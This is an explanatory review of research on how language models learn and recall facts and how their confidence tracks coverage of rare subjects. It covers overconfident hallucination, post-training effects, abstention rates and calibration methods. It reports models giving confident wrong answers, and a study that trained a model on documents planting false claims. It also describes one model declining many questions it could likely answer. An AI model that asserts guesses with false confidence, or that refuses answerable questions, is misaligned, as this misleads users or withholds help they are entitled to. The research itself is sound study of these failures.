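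In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language counted only 0.9% as much as one in the language of the question. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9%. Transfer was also close to zero between two identical copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, so differences in grammar or culture can't be the whole explanation.

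The earlier study of OLMo-7B attributed many of the model's correct Arabic answers to facts learned in English. The two findings are compatible if those facts were very common in English. At a rate of 5.9%, 5,000 English exposures would have the same effect as about 300 Arabic ones, if the rate holds for such large numbers.

Adding facts after pretraining is also slow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training the existing model Qwen3-8B on documents that presented 40 false claims as true. With one document per claim, the model accepted 8% of the claims. With 100 it accepted 28%, and with 500 only 32%. This curve is much flatter than the one for invented people, perhaps because some of the false claims conflicted with what the model had already learned.

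More exposures can make recall worse. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three existing models on the latest versions of about 9,000 Wikipedia pages related to 100 people and places. The training loss fell steadily, but recall rose and fell from one pass through the data to the next. OLMo's average score peaked at 49% after the second pass. A small Llama model trained for 100 passes on only the 100 main pages had its best recall after three to five passes, after which recall collapsed.

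Mousavi and colleagues conclude that models mostly learn new facts about subjects that were already common in their training text. They counted a subject as learned once a model scored at least 60% on questions about it, and few rare subjects reached that level. But at OLMo's best point, its average score had risen by 9 percentage points for rare subjects and 7 for common ones. The rare subjects started lower, so the 60% cut-off probably accounts for much of the apparent difference.

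### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A model may answer a question wrongly because it hasn't encoded the fact, or because it has encoded the fact but can't recall it. Calderon and Yona separate these causes by calling a fact *encoded* if the model can complete it in its original context, and *recalled* if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it. The experiments so far mostly treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model hasn't learned the fact.

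The WikiProfile test uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia pages. To test encoding, it gives the model the page's text up to the point where the answer appears, about 100 words, and has the model either continue the text or answer a question. The recall test has four questions per fact without this context, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in the reverse direction. Thirteen models answered every question eight times, with and without *thinking*, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer.

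The strongest models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share encoded but not recalled without thinking grew to 40%.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model is usually right on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it is usually right on all four questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would appear to encode 99% of the facts and recall only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. A model that passes one test on a fact is actually more likely to pass the others, so the exaggeration is smaller than in this example.

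A fairer comparison shows a smaller gap. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 failed on 17% when the questions followed the original direction and 26% when they were reversed. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the models, so the models could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

Even so, the 95% to 98% may overstate how much the models had stored. The researchers chose facts that were hard to guess, but 100 words of context can give clues.

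### Rare facts and thinking

Calderon and Yona also compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| Facts | Encoded | Recalled without thinking, if encoded | Recalled with thinking, if encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Rare | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The gap between popular and rare facts is 5 percentage points for encoding and 21 for recall. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all facts in each group that the model both encoded and recalled without thinking, which is 84% for popular facts and 60% for rare ones. Encoding rare facts as reliably as popular ones would have raised the 60% only to 63%, while recalling them as reliably would have raised it to 80%.

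This applies to a leading model and to facts that appear in Wikipedia. A birthday mentioned only in one local obituary is much rarer, and the model may never have stored it.

Thinking raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. The improvement is surprising because the questions needed no chain of reasoning. Repeated answers became more consistently right, so more varied guessing doesn't seem to be the cause. Among models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts that weren't encoded. Thinking therefore seems mainly to help a model recall facts it has already stored.

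*Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two ways that reasoning before answering can help a model recall a fact. The extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, which helps regardless of what the tokens contain. Writing down related facts can also lead the model to the right one, as when a person remembers a name by thinking about where they heard it. But the final answer is more likely to be wrong if the model invents some of those related facts.

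Models don't automatically use thinking well when recalling facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which already thinks before answering, to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. These gains are small, but the same instruction didn't help with mathematics. Training that rewarded right answers improved models' recall of stored knowledge.

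### Right answers inside the model

Researchers can sometimes detect the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, and researchers can translate its internal state at each layer into scores for the next token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this for eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 questions from Mallen and colleagues' PopQA dataset. When a model failed to choose the first token of the right answer, they checked whether that token had scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind.

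It had done so in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the method of translation. A control method trained on random labels found the right token in 10% to 15% of failures, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine answers. The comparable method trained on real labels beat this control by 14 to 21 percentage points. All three translation methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. So these small models probably contained some trace of the right answer in a minority of failures, but the size of that minority is uncertain.

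For some questions, a model gave the right answer with one prompt format but not with another. When Ruscio and Thompson copied the model's later-layer internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, the model chose the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the state from a different question worked in at most 12% of cases.

Getting the first token right often doesn't make the full answer right. The researchers also used their knowledge of the answer to strengthen the model's internal support for the right token. This corrected the first token in more than 80% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 30% to 38%. The edit worked about as well on failures with no detectable trace of the answer, so its success isn't evidence that the model had stored the fact.

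### No fixed number of exposures

Thinking can change how confident a model should be even when the facts and the number of exposures stay the same. If recalled answers are right 98% of the time and guesses 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples, Gemini 3 Pro's confidence in a rare fact should average about 61% without thinking and 78% with it.

Unlike the k set by source reliability, the k set by learning therefore depends on the size of the model, the mixture of training data, the precision of the arithmetic, the form of the question and the time allowed for thinking. A rule such as "be confident about any fact with more than 100 exposures" would have worked reasonably well for Lu and Zhang's 16-bit models, but it would have failed badly for the model that was trained on each biography 3,000 times and recalled almost none of them. Developers need to measure recall under the conditions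 in which people will use the model, and again when those conditions change.

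## How confident models are about rare subjects

When a model can't recall a fact, its confidence should equal m, the chance that a guess is right. For an obscure subject, a well-calibrated model would guess whatever is most common among similar subjects and give that guess a low probability. In tests, models often guess this way, but with far too much confidence.

### What models answer when they don't know

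In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. The models were the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured how famous a person or place was by counting the Wikipedia language editions that covered it.

Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more famous than the right answer, depending on the question set. For the open models, the range was 44% to 79%. Ni and colleagues conclude that models tend towards famous names when they haven't learned the answer, but the lower figures are weak evidence of this. If a model picked its wrong answers at random from the right answers to other questions, about half would be more famous than the truth. The open models' figures were close to that on films and songs (44% to 64%)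 but higher on basketball players' birthplaces (69% to 79%).

ChatGPT's typical answers show the same difference between films and birthplaces. For films, the median wrong answer was a director with pages in 5 language editions, compared with 21 for the median right answer, so the wrong answers were mostly less famous than the truth. For birthplaces, the median wrong answer was a city with pages in 186 editions, compared with 75 for the right one. ChatGPT also repeated the same cities, so its 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different places.

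The difference makes sense if models fall back on a wider average. A large city is a reasonable guess for an unknown player's birthplace because many players come from large cities, but even the busiest director made too small a share of all films to be a reasonable guess for an unknown one. The drift to famous answers is therefore strongest where the wider average favours a few candidates, as the credibility formula would predict.

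### Confidence that falls too little

A sensible guess can still be very unlikely to be right. Even the most common birthplace probably accounts for only a few per cent of basketball players, so a model's confidence in such a guess should be a few per cent too. Ni and colleagues read confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Films: right | Films: confidence | Songs: right | Songs: confidence | Birthplaces: right | Birthplaces: confidence |
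|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 99% | 72% | 95% | 35% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 90% | 36% | 79% | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44% | 88% | 19% | 84% | 8% | 80% |

The films were the most famous subjects, and the players were the least famous. ChatGPT's accuracy was 59 points lower on players than on films, and its confidence was 20 points lower. Qwen2.5's accuracy was 36 points lower on players, but its confidence was only 8 points lower.

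Ni and colleagues calculated confidence in a way that exaggerates the gap. They averaged the token probabilities, but once a model has written the first token of a name, the rest are often nearly certain. If a city's name has three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 1 and 1, the average is 0.8, but the model gave the whole name a probability of only 0.4. Qwen2.5's 80% confidence may therefore correspond to something like 40%, which would still be five times its accuracy of 8%.

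The researchers then looked only at wrong answers and asked what made a model more confident in some than in others. They correlated each of three measures with confidence while holding the other two fixed. The table gives the range of these correlations across the models they tested.

| Questions | Number of Wikipedia pages naming both subject and answer | Fame of the answer | Fame of the subject |
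|---|---|---|---|
| Films | +0.18 to +0.50 | −0.11 to +0.31 | +0.05 to +0.06 |
| Songs | +0.14 to +0.66 | −0.01 to +0.21 | −0.01 to +0.11 |
| Birthplaces | −0.10 to +0.04 | −0.10 to +0.10 | +0.16 to +0.17 |

On films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong answer that often appears alongside the subject, such as a film's producer named as its director. The answer's fame had a smaller and less consistent effect. On players' birthplaces, neither correlation was reliable. Ni and colleagues point out that few Wikipedia pages name both a player and a city, so the counts hardly vary, and that nearly all the guesses were famous cities. Models showed only a weak tendency to be more confident about better-known players. The correlations did not shrink as the Qwen2.5 models grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters.

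Confidence can reasonably rise with these counts, because an answer that often appears with the subject is also more likely to be right. In fact, the open models' confidence depended too little on them. Among film answers given with similar confidence, the right ones appeared with the film in 10 to 16 more Wikipedia pages, on average, than the wrong ones. Ni and colleagues later use the counts to correct the models' confidence.

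### Famous options in multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of long answers because the model only chooses a letter. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models four-option questions and measured each option's fame by its Wikipedia page views. The models' average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the chosen option was, but their accuracy fell from 45% when they chose an obscure option to 3% when they chose a very famous one.

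Much of this apparently extreme overconfidence comes from the design of the test. Only 4% to 10% of the right answers were very famous, depending on the source of the questions, and in several versions the researchers deliberately picked wrong options that were more famous than the right one. A very famous option was therefore almost always wrong, and accuracy would have fallen steeply even for a model whose choices didn't depend on fame.

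A fairer comparison keeps the question fixed and changes only the wrong options. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 67% right when the wrong options were all less famous than the right answer and 59% when they were all more famous. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 65% and 55%, and Llama 3 8B got about 45% either way. More famous wrong options therefore lowered the two stronger models' accuracy by 8 or 9 points, rather than the 42 points the first comparison suggests.

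In another version, the right option was "None of the above". The models chose it only 11% of the time, less than half as often as random guessing would have. They chose the most famous wrong option 34% of the time and the two obscure ones an average of about 28% each. Fame again had a modest effect, and the main problem was that the models rarely rejected every name on offer. How often they did so varied widely between models. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5 7B chose "None of the above" 3% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 69% of the time.

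### The case for cautious fallbacks

Other experiments suggest that neural networks should become less confident on unfamiliar material. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on one kind of input and tested them on inputs that were less and less like it. For example, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then tested it on sixes rotated further and further from upright. The predictions moved towards the best *constant prediction*, the one that would give the lowest average penalty on the training data if it were used for every input. For digits, this prediction gives each digit a probability equal to its share of the training data, roughly 10%.

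A network that falls back on the constant prediction, which is the wider average m, behaves like the credibility formula when n is zero. Kang and colleagues found this behavior in eight datasets and traced it to the size of the signals inside the network. An unfamiliar input poorly matches the patterns in the later layers, so its signal shrinks as it passes through them. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In a trained network, those constants alone produce something close to the best constant prediction.

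The evidence comes from image models and one small text classifier, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify when the pattern holds. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a further limit on the pattern. Networks whose outputs have no upper or lower limit can produce increasingly wild answers on unfamiliar inputs, whereas probabilities can't grow without limit because they must add up to one. It also argues that a plausible default is in some ways more dangerous than a wild answer because it arouses less suspicion. Naming a large city as an unknown player's birthplace is one such default.

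An obscure person's name may also not be unusual input in the way that an upside-down digit is. "Where was Anna Kovács born?" is an ordinary sentence made of common tokens, whether or not the model has learned anything about that Anna Kovács. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, small models that had learned about some invented people became too confident about others who were not in their training data, though they were still less confident about them than about the people they had learned about.

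### Post-training and confident errors

Much of the remaining difference between cautious and overconfident models may come from post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into an assistant. All the models Ni and colleagues tested had gone through it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training, and counted *confident errors*, wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95%.

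Before post-training, the models each made between 38 and 104 confident errors. Afterwards, they each made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper's tables are inconsistent about some of the counts and about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. All the tables show far more confident errors after post-training, but the smallest increase in them is about three and a half times.

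The errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. Because this range includes both obscure and moderately well-known subjects, the result shows only that errors were less common for very famous ones.

Huang and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, through each stage of its training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning makes the model more likely to give responses that people or other models rated higher, and less likely to give those rated lower. The last stage rewards answers that a program checks and finds correct. The final column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers.

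| Stage completed | Confident errors | Share of all answers with at least 95% confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 7% | 96% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 14% | 92% |
| Preference tuning | 621 | 24% | 88% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 852 | 28% | 87% |

After post-training, confident errors rose almost fourteenfold, but confident right answers also nearly quadrupled. Of the answers given with at least 95% confidence, 96% were right before post-training and 87% after it. Calibration got worse, since the second figure should also be at least 95%, but by much less than the rise in errors alone would suggest.

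Confident errors are also hard to detect by asking again. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and for 68% of the errors the model repeated the same false name. A measure based on agreement among repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51, almost chance, afterward.

### How training can sharpen a guess

Huang and colleagues blame preference tuning in particular. Its usual penalty for a pair of responses is

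−ln σ(βΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and Δ measures how much training has raised the preferred response's log probability relative to the rejected one's. The slope of this penalty is −βσ(−βΔ), which is never zero. Widening the gap therefore always lowers the penalty, even if the model has no knowledge that favours either response. The argument identifies a pressure towards overconfidence, but not its strength. The slope shrinks rapidly as the gap grows, and it applies to the pairs used in training, which may have little to do with obscure birthplaces.

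Later training could make a model overconfident without changing its answer. Suppose 5% of all players come from one city and 0.95% from each of 100 others. If a model has no information about a player, its best guess is the first city, with 5% confidence. If later training doubles all the differences in log probability, this has the effect of squaring each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one, which raises the first city to 22%. Quadrupling the differences raises it to 88%. The first city is still the best guess, but the model's confidence no longer shows that it is a guess.

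In Tülu 3, the most likely first token of an answer was typically about 3.5 times as probable as the second most likely before post-training and 7.6 times after it. This fits the account, although the figures cover all the questions, not just those the model couldn't answer.

The prompt accounts for a large part of the increase too. Huang and colleagues tested three of the post-trained models both in their usual chat format and with a bare question of the kind one would give to a pretrained model:

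| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, bare question | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |

Their counts don't support their conclusion that the changed parameters cause most of the increase in confident errors. With the bare question, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen3 and 15% for Llama 3. Kim and Kang likewise found that changing only the text before a fixed answer could make the same model look underconfident or overconfident. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because all three models still made at least four times as many confident errors with the bare question as they had before post-training.

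### The examples that set the fallback

Post-training doesn't have to produce confident guesses. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions and varied the answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by having the pretrained model answer it 12 times and counting the wrong answers.

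| Answers used in fine-tuning | Response to new questions as they became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the true answer for the rest | More and more replies of "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | "I don't know" about equally often, whether familiar or not |

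The explanation resembles that of the 2023 experiments. Fine-tuning can't easily teach the model facts it didn't learn in pretraining, but the model can still lower its penalty by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions generally look like. If those answers are always names, it learns to supply a name. The third row shows that the model doesn't just repeat "I don't know" as often as it saw the phrase, which has to be attached to the questions the model can't answer.

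Rewards have the same effect. In one version of the trivia test, the researchers gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can only help under these rules, and on unfamiliar questions the model increasingly guessed. In another version, "I don't know" scored zero. A model with a chance p of being right then gains from answering only if

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.6

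and the model increasingly declined to answer.

These results help explain how networks can drift towards the wider average while chatbots remain overconfident. A pretrained model trained on little text about a player can spread its probability over many cities, so its best guess has a low probability. Post-training can then raise that probability without changing the guess, or train the model to always give a definite answer. The confidence users see therefore depends on post-training as well as coverage. This account is plausible, but no single experiment has tested all of it. Pretraining is also partly responsible, because Zucchet and colleagues found confident errors without any post-training.

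### Where stated confidence comes from

The probability a model assigns to an answer comes directly from the process that produces the answer. When a model writes "90%" after its answer, it is generating more text, and it may have learned to write such figures from text unrelated to the question.

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked in the training data of open models for the source of these figures. For each question, they searched for ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence figure. They estimated each document's influence by checking whether training on it would change the model in the same direction as training on the model's own reply. They then paired the documents and counted how often the one about the subject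 had more influence than the one about confidence.

The document about the subject had more influence in 44% of the pairs for OLMo2-13B, 59% for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B. The researchers conclude that the largest model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. However, the differences are small, and a search for shared words can miss relevant documents. The results also barely changed when the researchers left the confidence figure out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it may equally mean that the method can't explain why a model wrote 90% instead of 60%.

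*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found, mainly by studying Google's Gemma 3 27B, that the model assesses its answer immediately after finishing it, before it reaches the place where it has to state its confidence. The clearest evidence comes from copying internal states between questions. When the researchers copied the state at the line break after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence answer, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the text hadn't changed. Copying in the opposite direction raised it. Copying states between two answers with similar confidence had much less effect.

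They also blocked the model's access to the question and answer when it wrote its confidence. This made almost no difference, so the model must have used an assessment it had stored earlier. In a short prompt, blocking its access to the line break after the answer changed the confidence figure in about 21% of cases.

This assessment reflects more than answer probability. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the internal state after the answer explained 38%. That helps to explain why stated confidence and answer probability often disagree. The stored assessment was no better than answer probability at identifying mistakes, although Kumaran and colleagues describe it as richer. On trivia questions, answer probability had an AUROC of 0.75 and stated confidence had 0.71.

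In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two 3-billion-parameter models, focusing on cases where a model was very confident in its own wrong answer but much less confident when the researchers replaced that answer with the right one. By comparing the model's internal activity with each answer, they identified a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing fewer than 0.6% of the connections in each model eliminated 74% to 79% of its preference for high confidence figures over low ones in these cases.

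Largely the same components mattered for three different sets of questions, which suggests a general tendency to give high figures. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the activity of the ten most important components in Llama 3.2 3B with an average value, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.02 and the Brier score from 0.50 to 0.16. But a model that got 20% of its answers right would also have a Brier score of 0.16 if it gave every answer 20% confidence. The change may therefore have brought average confidence to a sensible level without making it differ much between known and unknown facts.

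### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

A model would have a better basis for its confidence if it could detect how much training data it had on a subject. Some models contain signals of this kind. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that indicate whether the model recognises a particular athlete, film, song or city. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names made a chat version refuse questions about familiar subjects, and strengthening the pattern for known names made it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

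*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a question triggers activity that leads the model to decline to answer. A familiar name suppresses that activity and lets the model answer.

Such a signal could give the model a rough estimate of n without a search of its training data. But it would mainly reflect how often the subject is mentioned, and the chance of recall depends on how often the fact is mentioned. The Hungarian chemist in the earlier example had 2,000 pages, but only 12 gave her birthplace. A signal that responds to her name would be as strong for a question about her birthplace as for a question about her university.

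In Anthropic's work, Claude 3.5 Haiku made this type of error when asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It named a very famous paper that other people had written. Apparently, it recognised his name well enough to suppress its default refusal but could not recall his papers. The weak correlation on basketball players, where the models were slightly more confident in wrong birthplaces for better-known players, is also what one would expect if recognising a name raises confidence in whatever answer follows.

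### Wrong answers and abstentions in recent models

Newer models know much more than those in most of these experiments, but many are still very overconfident on less-covered subjects. For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,064 questions about local customs, history and language from sources in 11 languages. They didn't count how often each fact appears in training data, but they chose facts that are unlikely to be common in English text. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence.

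The selection of questions makes these results look somewhat worse than they would on an ordinary set. The researchers first tried the questions on three models, reviewed those that the models answered correctly too often, and revised or replaced some of them. Even a well-calibrated model would look overconfident on questions chosen partly because models get them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported calibration error (ECE) of 39 points is also puzzling, because a model with its accuracy of 68% can't be overconfident by more than 32 points on average.

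The counts of right, wrong and missing answers are easier to interpret. The last column is the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 30% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 43% | 2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 48% | 2% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | 34% | 18% | 66% |
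| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 22% | 39% | 36% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining. Claude Opus 4.7 declined much more often. Compared with Opus 4.6, it declined an additional 21% of the questions, and its share of wrong answers fell by 12 percentage points and its share of right answers by 9. If the two models could answer roughly the same questions correctly, about two in five of the extra abstentions replaced a right answer. Declining at random would have been worse, since 58% of the answers Opus 4.6 gave were right, but Opus 4.7 was still not very good at declining only the questions it would have got wrong.

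Whether a model declined a question may sometimes have depended more on the question's language than on the model's knowledge. On a score that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on those the model answered, Opus 4.7 scored 69 in French, compared with 68 for Opus 4.6. It scored 11 in Chinese, compared with 44, and 17 in Thai, compared with 51. The newer model is unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's knowledge about China and Thailand. It probably declined many questions in those languages that it could have answered.

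By November 2026, models still differed widely in this respect. On Artificial Analysis' test, which has different questions from *MSQA*, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer rather than declining when it didn't have the right one. Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% and declined nearly every question it would otherwise have got wrong. To judge whether it declines more often on subjects with less data, one would also need to know how many of the declined questions it could have answered correctly.

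## Methods for making confidence follow coverage

Developers can try to correct overconfidence about rare subjects by giving a program counts of how often each subject is mentioned, by grading the model's answers to similar questions, by building a measure of evidence into the network, or by rewarding the model for reporting its confidence honestly. They can also let the model look the answer up, which raises its accuracy instead of lowering its confidence.

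### Adding counts to a calibrator

A *calibrator* is a small program that learns from graded answers how to convert a model's raw confidence into a more accurate figure. Ni and colleagues built one for their questions about films, songs and basketball players. They trained a separate small neural network for each model and question set to estimate the probability that an answer was right. Each network's inputs were the model's answer probability and the three counts from their study of wrong answers: the subject's fame, the answer's fame and the number of Wikipedia pages naming both.

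On average, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.050, and confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the counts. *Isotonic regression*, a standard method that fits a never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy, uses only the answer probability, yet it did almost as well on one measure and better on the other. The last column of the table shows how often answers were classified correctly when those above a chosen confidence cut-off were treated as right and the rest as wrong.

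| Input to the calibrator | ECE | Confidence in wrong answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw answer probability) | 0.356 | 0.765 | 77.1% |
| Answer probability (isotonic regression) | 0.038 | 0.305 | 77.1% |
| Answer probability and the subject's fame | 0.054 | 0.322 | 77.9% |
| Answer probability and pages naming both | 0.051 | 0.265 | 82.6% |
| Answer probability and all three counts | 0.050 | 0.254 | 83.7% |
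| Answer probability and the model's own estimates of the counts | 0.049 | 0.314 | 79.0% |

Isotonic regression accounts for 90% of the fall in confidence in wrong answers. The models were overconfident nearly everywhere, so a calibrator could correct their average confidence by lowering every score. But it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones with the same raw confidence, which the counts helped to do. Ni and colleagues' own network had an ECE of 0.052 and an AUROC of 0.840 when given only the answer probability. Adding the number of pages that name both subject and answer barely changed ECE but raised AUROC to 0.877 and lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123.

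The subject's fame, the closest of the three counts to an insurer's n, was the least useful for verdicts. The number of pages naming both the subject and the answer was the most useful, but perhaps not only because it measures coverage. If a film's page names its director, a wrong name will usually appear with the film on few pages or none. For four of the five open models, the median wrong answer about a film appeared with it on no pages, compared with 11 to 24 pages for the median right answer. Looking up this count therefore comes close to looking up the answer. The count helped much less with basketball players, for whom such pages are scarce, raising correct verdicts only from 68.7% to 69.9%.

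Having the model estimate the counts itself removed the need for Wikipedia but kept less than a third of the improvement in verdicts. A model that doesn't know who directed a film probably also can't judge well how often a name appears with that film.

The calibrator also depends on learning from questions similar to the ones it will be used on. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.041 on the question set it had learned from, with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions. On a different question set, its ECE was 0.147, slightly worse than the 0.137 of a calibrator that didn't use counts.

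### Few graded answers in each domain

A developer without mention counts can grade some of the model's answers in each domain and treat the domains as an insurer treats its groups. In this case, n is the number of graded answers, not the number of mentions.

Suppose the developer has graded 50 answers in each of 40 domains. The model got 60% right overall, and the variance of the observed accuracies is 0.0146. The average variance within domains, W, is 0.23, so chance alone would produce a variance of 0.23/50 = 0.0046. That leaves 0.010 for B, the variance of true accuracy between domains, which is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The credibility constant is then

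k = W/B = 0.23/0.010 = 23 graded answers

The developer now adds three domains with 5, 50 and 500 graded answers. The model gets 40% right in each.

| Graded answers | Z | Estimated accuracy | Typical error, domain's own accuracy alone | Typical error, weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 56% | 21 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 0.68 | 46% | 7 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 0.96 | 41% | 2 points | 2 points |

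If the model got two of only five graded answers right in a domain, the developer should lower its confidence there by only 4 points from the overall 60%, because five answers are weak evidence that the model is less accurate in that domain. With 500 graded answers, confidence should depend almost entirely on the model's accuracy in that domain.

The developer can lower all the model's confidence figures in the second domain until they average 46%, which keeps their order, rather than giving every answer there 46% confidence. A developer who can count mentions of each subject could also define the domains as bands of coverage, such as subjects with one to ten mentions, so that confidence follows coverage directly.

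### Recognising the domain from its questions

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) tried to calibrate a model in a new domain without grading any answers there. They trained a second language model to read 20 questions from the domain and predict how accurate the first model would be above each of ten confidence levels. For training, they made 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and used graded answers to calculate the correct prediction for each mixture.

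They compared this with *temperature scaling*, which uses a single constant to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The table shows average ECE on new mixtures of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Method | PaLM 2 Large | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Temperature from 20 graded answers in the mixture | 0.079 | 0.120 |
| Temperature from all subjects | 0.063 | 0.099 |
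| Second model reading 20 ungraded questions | 0.053 | 0.074 |
| The mixture's true accuracy curve | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The middle rows show the two extremes of the credibility formula. Choosing a temperature from 20 answers gives the local data full weight, and it made calibration worse. Choosing one from all subjects gives the local data no weight, and it helped little or not at all. Li and colleagues didn't test a weighted average of the two temperatures, as the formula would suggest. Their second model instead uses the wording of the questions to identify the domain, much as Jang's network learned which parts of a city resemble each other. It reduced the error more than either temperature did, but most of the error remained. The method also covers only multiple-choice questions, so it is uncertain how well it would work for open questions, such as those about birthplaces.

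*Multicalibration*, a stricter goal that Ursula Hebert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires confidence to match accuracy at every confidence level within each of many groups, even when the groups overlap. The usual procedure finds a group and confidence level with a large gap between confidence and accuracy, shifts those answers' confidence to close it, and repeats until no large gaps remain. Detommaso and colleagues applied the idea to language models. For the Hungarian chemist, the groups could include Hungarians, chemists and people with few mentions, so the developer wouldn't have to choose one reference class.

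As in insurance, estimates from small groups are unreliable. With five graded answers, the typical error in a group's accuracy is about 21 points, so a gap of 20 points may be due to chance. The procedure therefore has to use large groups or multiply each shift by a factor like Z.

### Networks that count evidence

Some networks have the credibility formula built into their design. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, developed one for classification, and Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, extended it to predicting measurements and counts. In the report's symbols, the later version's estimate is

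(k × m + n × x) / (k + n)

Here x is the network's prediction for an input, m is a fixed default prediction, and k is the number of imaginary observations supporting that default. The weight on x is Z = n/(n + k).

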